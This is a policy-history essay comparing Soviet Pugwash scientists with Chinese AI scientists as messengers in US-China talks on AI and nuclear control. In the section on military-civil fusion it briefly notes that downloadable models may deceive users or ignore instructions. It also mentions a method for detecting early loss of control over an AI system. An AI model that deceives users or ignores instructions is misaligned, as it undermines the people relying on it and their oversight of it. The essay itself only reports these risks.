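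The December news is mostly about nuclear weapons. On the day he met Trump, Xi also hosted a three-way summit with Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. The three leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The summit was an obvious occasion to bring Russia into the 2024 statement, as Sun had suggested in May. But the Arms Control Association does not list AI among the main points of their statement, and it found no steps towards limiting arsenals. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

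### Did unofficial talks supply the idea of human control?

Diplomats call unofficial meetings between experts or former officials "Track II" talks. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, began a series of these talks on AI and national security in 2019. The series had been running for five years when Xi accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons. As a former vice foreign minister, Fu also had easy access to the foreign ministry, which would have handled the statement.

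But Beijing didn't need scientists to tell it what Washington wanted, because Western governments had put the idea in writing before Xi accepted it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep people in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same promise.

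Chinese writers had also recognised the danger early. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) cites a 2019 article in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs* on how AI might increase the risk of nuclear war, and a 2021 article on AI and strategic stability in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' own newspaper. These articles may have drawn on foreign research or unofficial talks, but officers could read about the problem in *PLA Daily* three years before the Lima summit.

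The computer scientists are less likely to have been the source, because none of the red lines that Yao and his colleagues agreed on in Beijing in March 2024 dealt with the command of existing nuclear forces.

Henry Kissinger was another possible messenger. The former secretary of state, who had met Soviet academicians in Moscow in 1967, met Xi in July 2023. That October he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published an article urging the United States and China to negotiate about AI. His meeting with Xi is also evidence of access, but not of influence on the statement.

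The case that Track II talks influenced the two governments is much weaker than the case for Pugwash in 1962, when scientists proposed a specific device, the sealed seismograph. "Human control" is a general phrase that several governments were already using, so it probably did not come from the unofficial talks. The talks may have helped Chinese officials understand what the Americans meant and judge that agreeing would be safe, but showing this would require a memorandum from Fu's centre or the recollection of someone who worked on the Chinese side.

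People who take part in such talks naturally think them worthwhile. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Fu's centre, CISS, covers whether Track II is "merely talking", shared terminology, and the danger of building AI into early warning and command systems. The centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, hosted two university scholars and a researcher from Alibaba.

Chinese scholars' proposals more closely match the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026. On 12 May Xiao called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, and warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also proposed incident reporting and crisis communication. Washington had proposed an alert system before the summit, so these scholars probably did not start the idea, but they may have made it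 easier for Beijing to agree.

American visitors were meanwhile taking their own ideas to China. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April, about two weeks before Trump's visit. They went as private researchers, though two of them had worked on AI or technology for the American government. One presented a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. They spoke to Chinese researchers, company representatives and some officials, whom they do not name. When Bessent described the coming dialogue a few weeks later, he gave more emphasis to hackers and other outsiders getting hold of powerful models than to loss of control, the visitors' main subject.

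### What the armed forces plan to do with AI

In 2022 Xi told the party congress that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, should speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The PLA calls its broader shift to AI "intelligentisation". In earlier decades it worked on "informatisation", connecting its units with networks and supplying them with data. Now it wants AI to analyse the data, advise commanders and operate machines.

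Yuan writes that the PLA is pursuing both at once. It has goals for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of its founding, and intends to complete its modernisation by 2035. Chinese strategists speak of "overtaking on the curve", which means using a new technology to pass a rival that is ahead in older ones. Yuan judges that China has not yet passed the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly.

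The PLA is working on AI for almost everything an army does, including early warning, choosing targets, planning supplies, electronic warfare and training. It also wants uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea, under water and in the air. Its projects include robot dogs that run on DeepSeek's models. Chinese analysts expect AI to help commanders see, judge, decide and act faster than an enemy can. This use is the hardest to reconcile with a promise of human control, because checking a machine's advice takes time.

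Chinese analysts also discuss the risks of military AI. An AI system might misjudge an attack because its data are poor or an enemy has tampered with the system, or it might leave leaders too little time to think. Neither side can predict what the other's AI will do in a crisis, and each might fear that the other could find and destroy its nuclear forces.

Much of this worry is about American AI. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies on some of them surviving a first strike. If American AI could track Chinese mobile launchers and submarines, fewer of those weapons would survive, and better American missile defences could stop some of the missiles China fired back. A Chinese general who believes this may want restraint, but he could equally conclude that China needs more warheads and faster warning systems. Soviet and American planners reasoned similarly about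 missile defence in the 1960s.

Chinese military writers do publish warnings about AI, which one might not expect given Lee's finding that published doctrine contains little support for restraint. But the warnings mostly describe risks to manage while the PLA adopts AI. No Chinese weapon is publicly known to have been cancelled or delayed because of them.

### Who could advise the armed forces

There is no public evidence that Yao, Xue or Zhang Ya-Qin has any say in these plans. The PLA has its own academies and research institutes, and its own people lecture the Politburo on defence. Gao Wen is the most likely exception, because his laboratory reportedly has links to the military. If he advises the armed forces, though, he may be helping them use AI rather than urging restraint.

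Civilian AI technology reaches the Chinese military more easily than scientists' advice does. The government encourages "military-civil fusion", a policy of using civilian research and companies to strengthen the armed forces. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, the military can put it in a robot without consulting the people who trained it. Those people may know that the model sometimes deceives its users or ignores instructions, but the officers may not.

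Soviet insiders such as Sakharov, Velikhov and Shchukin usually knew both. This knowledge did not guarantee success, since Sakharov still failed to stop the second test of 1962. It did not always lead to caution either. In China, Zhu Guangya used his position to ask for more tests. But an official could not dismiss such men by saying that they had never seen the plans, whereas he could say this to Yao or Xue about a PLA command system.

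Soviet scientists also sat in official delegations, and in 1958 they studied how to verify a test ban before the governments negotiated one. On military AI, the leaders of China and the United States have endorsed human control first, and no published work by their experts defines it or explains how to verify it. Human control is also harder to verify from outside than a test ban, because a seismograph beyond the test site can record an underground explosion, while nobody watching a drone can tell whether an officer or a program chose the target.

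Civilian scientists could help with part of this problem without seeing secret plans. They could study how often people accept a machine's bad advice when they have only minutes to decide, or which records a weapon would have to keep to show who gave an order. MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to send technical experts to the new dialogue along with senior officials. If Beijing did so, scientists from the Tsinghua group or the state's testing laboratories would be natural candidates. But a delegation under He Lifeng would still need someone from the Central Military Commission to promise anything about weapons.

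## Control of foreign contacts and the cost of disagreement

Governments decide which of their scientists may discuss weapons with foreigners, and they seldom choose people likely to embarrass them. A scientist allowed to attend a meeting may therefore be giving his government's opinion, whatever he thinks himself. Historians can partly check this for the Soviet Union, because the Academy of Sciences kept its instructions to delegates and the reports they wrote afterwards.

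### How Moscow prepared its delegates

The party's highest committee approved the four Soviet citizens who went to the first Pugwash conference in 1957. Three were scientists. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially an interpreter and aide, but he also watched the meeting for the KGB. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020), a study based on the Academy's records, shows how closely the party managed the group.

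Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, had trained as a chemist but worked as an administrator. He had joined the party in 1932 and was the Academy's chief scientific secretary. He remained head of the group until he died in December 1962. Millionshchikov took over in 1964.

For the second conference, in Quebec in 1958, Topchiev's delegation received twelve pages of directives. The delegates were to link the Sputnik satellite to a choice between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. They were also to say that radiation from weapons was dangerous but that peaceful nuclear installations were not. At the third conference, in Austria that September, they were to seek a condemnation of American and British military operations in the Middle East.

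The instructions for the 1959 meeting in Baden, near Vienna, dealt more closely with the science. Delegates had to rebut "unjustified objections" from the Americans and British about underground and high-altitude explosions. They therefore left Moscow with a set answer to whether instruments could detect such explosions, which was a question for physicists.

The Soviet scientists may still have believed what they said. Many sincerely wanted a test ban, and the party's position on it was close to that of many Western participants. Lüscher thinks the scientists were loyal to both the state and their foreign colleagues, and had to satisfy both.

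Soviet delegates reported to the Academy and the party when they came home. After the Moscow conference of 1960, the participants publicly called the atmosphere "cordial and constructive". The Soviet delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the start and named Paul Doty as someone who often provoked them. Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, also found that the delegation's arguments there fully matched the party's guidelines. But the internal reports are biased too, because delegates who wanted to travel again had to show that they had defended the party line, which gave them reason to exaggerate the quarrels.

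### What Topchiev brought back

A supervised delegate could still carry a foreign idea to the leadership. In Quebec the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested private talks among ten or fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev put the proposal to Khrushchev in June 1958, with the support of Kurchatov and the weapons minister, Slavsky. The party leadership approved it on 17 June, but the talks did not take place until 1960, after the Moscow conference. They grew into the group in which Doty and Millionshchikov later discussed missile defence.

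Topchiev was less helpful with Szilard's next idea. In September 1959 Szilard sent a paper to Khrushchev through Topchiev. It described how the two powers could live with nuclear weapons by deterring each other. Topchiev told the Central Committee that Szilard wanted to legalise nuclear weapons and draw up a "cynical price list" of cities to destroy. He advised against publishing the paper in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev did not answer it.

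Szilard's view started from mutual deterrence, which contradicted the official demand for complete disarmament, so Topchiev could hardly have recommended it. But the American case against missile defence started from mutual deterrence too. The paper reached the Central Committee because the party trusted Topchiev, but it came with a hostile summary because he was loyal to the party.

### Sakharov's letter and his essay

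On 21 July 1967, a month after Kosygin had rejected McNamara's argument at Glassboro, Sakharov wrote a secret letter to the party leadership about missile defence. He urged the leaders to take the Americans at their word and agree that both countries would stop building such systems. He also asked permission to publish an article on the subject in a Soviet newspaper, which he thought would help American scientists restrain the hawks in their country. The authorities did not let him publish it.

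The following year he wrote an essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, without waiting for permission. He repeated his doubts about missile defence and also called for cooperation with the West and for open debate without official pressure. Readers typed copies with carbon paper and passed them on. Someone smuggled a copy abroad, the *New York Times* published it, and more than 18 million reprints appeared in 1968 and 1969, according to von Hippel. *The KGB File of Andrei Sakharov*, a collection of documents, includes a report on the essay that Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the secret police, sent to the Central Committee.

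The authorities barred Sakharov from weapons work, and he took a research post in Moscow. They probably did so because he had published abroad without permission and told the party how to treat its critics, rather than because of his opinion of missile defence. They had not removed him for his 1967 letter on that subject, and in 1972 Brezhnev signed a treaty close to what the letter had recommended.

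Other dissidents then asked Sakharov to support their appeals, and he stood outside courtrooms during their trials. His fame as a designer of the hydrogen bomb protected him until January 1980, when he denounced the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to the *New York Times*. The government exiled him to Gorky, where Western journalists could not reach him. He went on hunger strikes, and the authorities force-fed him. Pyotr Kapitsa, who had lost his own institute under Stalin, wrote to Andropov on Sakharov's behalf in November 1980, without success.

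### Why Artsimovich and Millionshchikov kept their posts

Artsimovich had also disagreed with the leadership. In February 1966 he joined Sakharov, Kapitsa and other well-known scientists and artists in a letter to Brezhnev that opposed any rehabilitation of Stalin. He still headed the Academy's physics division when he died in 1973.

No known document explains why officials left him alone. The reason may be that he did not become a public critic after the letter, and that with foreigners he defended Soviet policy or changed the subject, as Doty found at the Moscow meeting of December 1967.

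Millionshchikov, who had more official posts to lose, was even more cautious. At the same meeting, five months after Sakharov's letter, he was not yet ready to raise the question with his government. His caution compares poorly with Sakharov's directness, but the leadership kept sending him to meet the Americans.

Artsimovich died in March 1973 and Millionshchikov in May, before the hardest test of loyalty came that August, when forty academicians condemned Sakharov in a letter to *Pravda*, the party newspaper. Two of the signatories, Dmitri Skobeltsyn and Aleksandr Vinogradov, had represented the Soviet Union at Pugwash.

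### Who can leave China

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether Yao or Xue receives written instructions before an international meeting. Academics at China's state universities normally need their employer's approval to travel abroad for work, so officials can stop a professor from attending without giving a public reason. Beijing had managed academics' travel much like officials' travel, but it relaxed some of the limits in 2016.

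The newer restrictions apply mainly to people who build AI models. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports said DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that by May 2026 important staff at private companies, including Alibaba, needed official approval to go abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

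In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chips also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that summarised the report, noted that this was not a complete travel ban and might not apply to every family. All these accounts depend on anonymous sources, and although they agree, several come from the same news organisation.

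A published regulation now covers part of this. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) reported on 31 July that Premier Li Qiang had signed it, and it took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, in Sinocism's translation, the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

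As written, the regulation is narrower than the reported practice. Song and Guan, two lawyers who analysed it for technology companies, stress that officials need a violation to ban someone from leaving and cannot do so merely because of his job or employer. But officials decide what counts as endangering security. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned in an AFP story, The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that they could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's column on the rule, had found no reported use of it by 6 November.

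These controls affect what foreign scientists can learn. An engineer at DeepSeek may know how an unreleased model behaves in tests, but a Tsinghua professor is more likely to get permission to talk about AI safety in London. The Soviet government similarly kept Sakharov away from Pugwash because he knew secrets. Meetings in China avoid the need for permission to travel, and the chief executive of Zhipu signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing. He would still have had to decide how much to tell foreigners about his company's models.

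### What scientists can say in China

Chinese scientists have said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and no AI researcher is publicly known to have lost a job for saying so. Criticising the leadership is much more dangerous. In 2018 Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, published an essay attacking Xi's growing personal power. The university suspended him the next year and dismissed him in 2020, after police detained him.

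Experts can also get into trouble for stating unwelcome facts, especially abroad. In December 2024 the economist Gao Shanwen told an audience in Washington that China's recent growth might have been around 2 per cent a year, well below the official figure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi ordered an investigation and that the authorities stopped Gao from speaking in public.

Neither man worked on AI, but a scientist at Tsinghua would presumably know about both cases. They suggest that he can safely describe a danger the government has also recognised, but that it would be riskier to say Xi's targets for spreading AI are making that danger worse.

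### Barriers on the American side

The United States has also made these contacts difficult. The 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow was due to open in April, but too few suitable American scientists accepted. The organisers postponed it to September, and then to late November, after the presidential election. Sachse found that the Americans feared the KGB less than being attacked at home as communist sympathisers. Jerome Wiesner, soon to be Kennedy's science adviser, wanted Linus Pauling to stay away because a Senate subcommittee was threatening Pauling with contempt charges. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse 2020), which introduces the book containing Sachse's study, describes organisers who had to guard against manipulation by Moscow while Western critics called them communist "stooges".

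American scientists could refuse an invitation without asking permission, and Pauling did not lose his freedom. But in 1960 political pressure in America delayed the conference, which Topchiev was eager to hold.

Today the American barriers mostly concern technology. In 2025 Washington put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, so American suppliers need a licence to sell them certain products. The Wire China predicted that listing the academy, a CnAISDA member, would make international work on AI risks harder. The blacklist does not forbid conversation, but a cautious American university may avoid conversations that could count as transferring technology. In 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion from entering the United States.

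American companies have made agreement awkward for Chinese scientists in another way. In a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic urged Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. In one of the paper's scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates rule-making. Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the company should have been calling for dialogue. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, which Xue has advised. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown four months later, a Chinese scientist who supported him would have seemed to side with a company that wanted to hold China back.

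### Yao, Xue and Zhang beside the official line

Yao has been the boldest of the three. In June 2025 he called for attention to "existential risks" from AI, according to MIRI. This was stronger than anything Xi had yet said in public about AI, but it did not oppose Xi's policy, since the regulator's framework already contained similar warnings.

Xue stays closer to the government. In a public discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders on 29 April 2026, he complained that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. His view fits easily with Premier Li's call the previous summer for a global framework with broad consensus. Zeng Yi, on the same panel, said there was no practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. His warning fits less well with a national plan to put AI everywhere, although he did not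 mention the plan.

Zhang combines warnings with optimism about the industry. In talks in 2025 he said that AI agents had at least doubled the risks, but he also expected them to spread through the economy. Beijing's policy on agents has a similar mixture.

The joint statements are further from official policy than most of what the three scientists have said separately. The Shanghai statement asked for proof of safety before deployment, and China has no such rule for loss of control. But the scientists addressed all governments and did not accuse Beijing of anything, so officials could treat the request as advice.

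After the foreign ministry rejected a slowdown in September 2026, open disagreement became easier to recognise, because it meant supporting some version of the proposal or criticising the ministry's answer. None of the three is known to have done either. Xue came nearest with his December warning to companies in Hong Kong. The warning is a good reason for going more slowly, but he does not draw that conclusion in the published accounts.

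The scientists may be silent because they are afraid, or because they think the ministry was right about terms that would have kept China behind. They may also have objected in a private report or at a closed meeting. Foreigners cannot tell which, so the scientists' public agreement with the government is weaker evidence of what they think.

### Trusted messengers and independent critics

Western scientists had the same difficulty with Soviet delegates. At the Austrian conference in 1958, Topchiev read out a welcome telegram from Khrushchev. Some Western participants took it as proof that the Soviet scientists merely repeated their government's position. By his own account, Topchiev persuaded them that the telegram showed how much Soviet scientists influenced the government.

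Sakharov wrote to the Pugwash conferences in 1975 and again, from exile, in 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, quotes his description of the Soviet delegates as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". He thought their discipline made the meetings less useful for discussing world security. He wrote the second letter for the anniversary meeting in Canada, but it never arrived.

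If Sakharov was right, agreement between scientists at Pugwash was much weaker evidence than it appeared. When two physicists reach the same answer independently, their agreement is some reason to believe it, but a physicist who got his answer from his government adds nothing to the scientific case.

But the Americans also wanted to know what Moscow might accept, and a trusted delegate could tell them more about that than an independent one. Millionshchikov could tell them his government's real condition, which was that limits on defence had to come with limits on offensive missiles. He could also report their reply to influential people in Moscow. Sakharov understood the weapons better than Millionshchikov and gave the leadership better advice in 1967, but he could not promise the Americans anything.

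The cases where Evangelista found that scientists influenced Soviet decisions mostly support this defence of the trusted scientists. Velikhov could bring American seismologists to Kazakhstan because Gorbachev protected him. Even Sakharov's public advice on Star Wars in 1987 came after Gorbachev had let him return to Moscow. A scientist could change what people thought without official approval, as Sakharov did with his essay, but needed that approval to open a test site to foreigners.

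The defence works only if the messenger reports honestly to his own side. Topchiev's note on Szilard's paper shows what can go wrong, and the Americans could not know what he had written. Foreign scientists who meet Yao or Xue likewise cannot see what either man tells Beijing afterwards.

They can still judge some public statements better than others. When Xue says that people must control AI, he may believe it, but he is also repeating official policy. In 2023 he and Yao asked for a fixed share of research spending to go to safety. That request is better evidence of what they believe, because Beijing had not proposed it and has not adopted it since.
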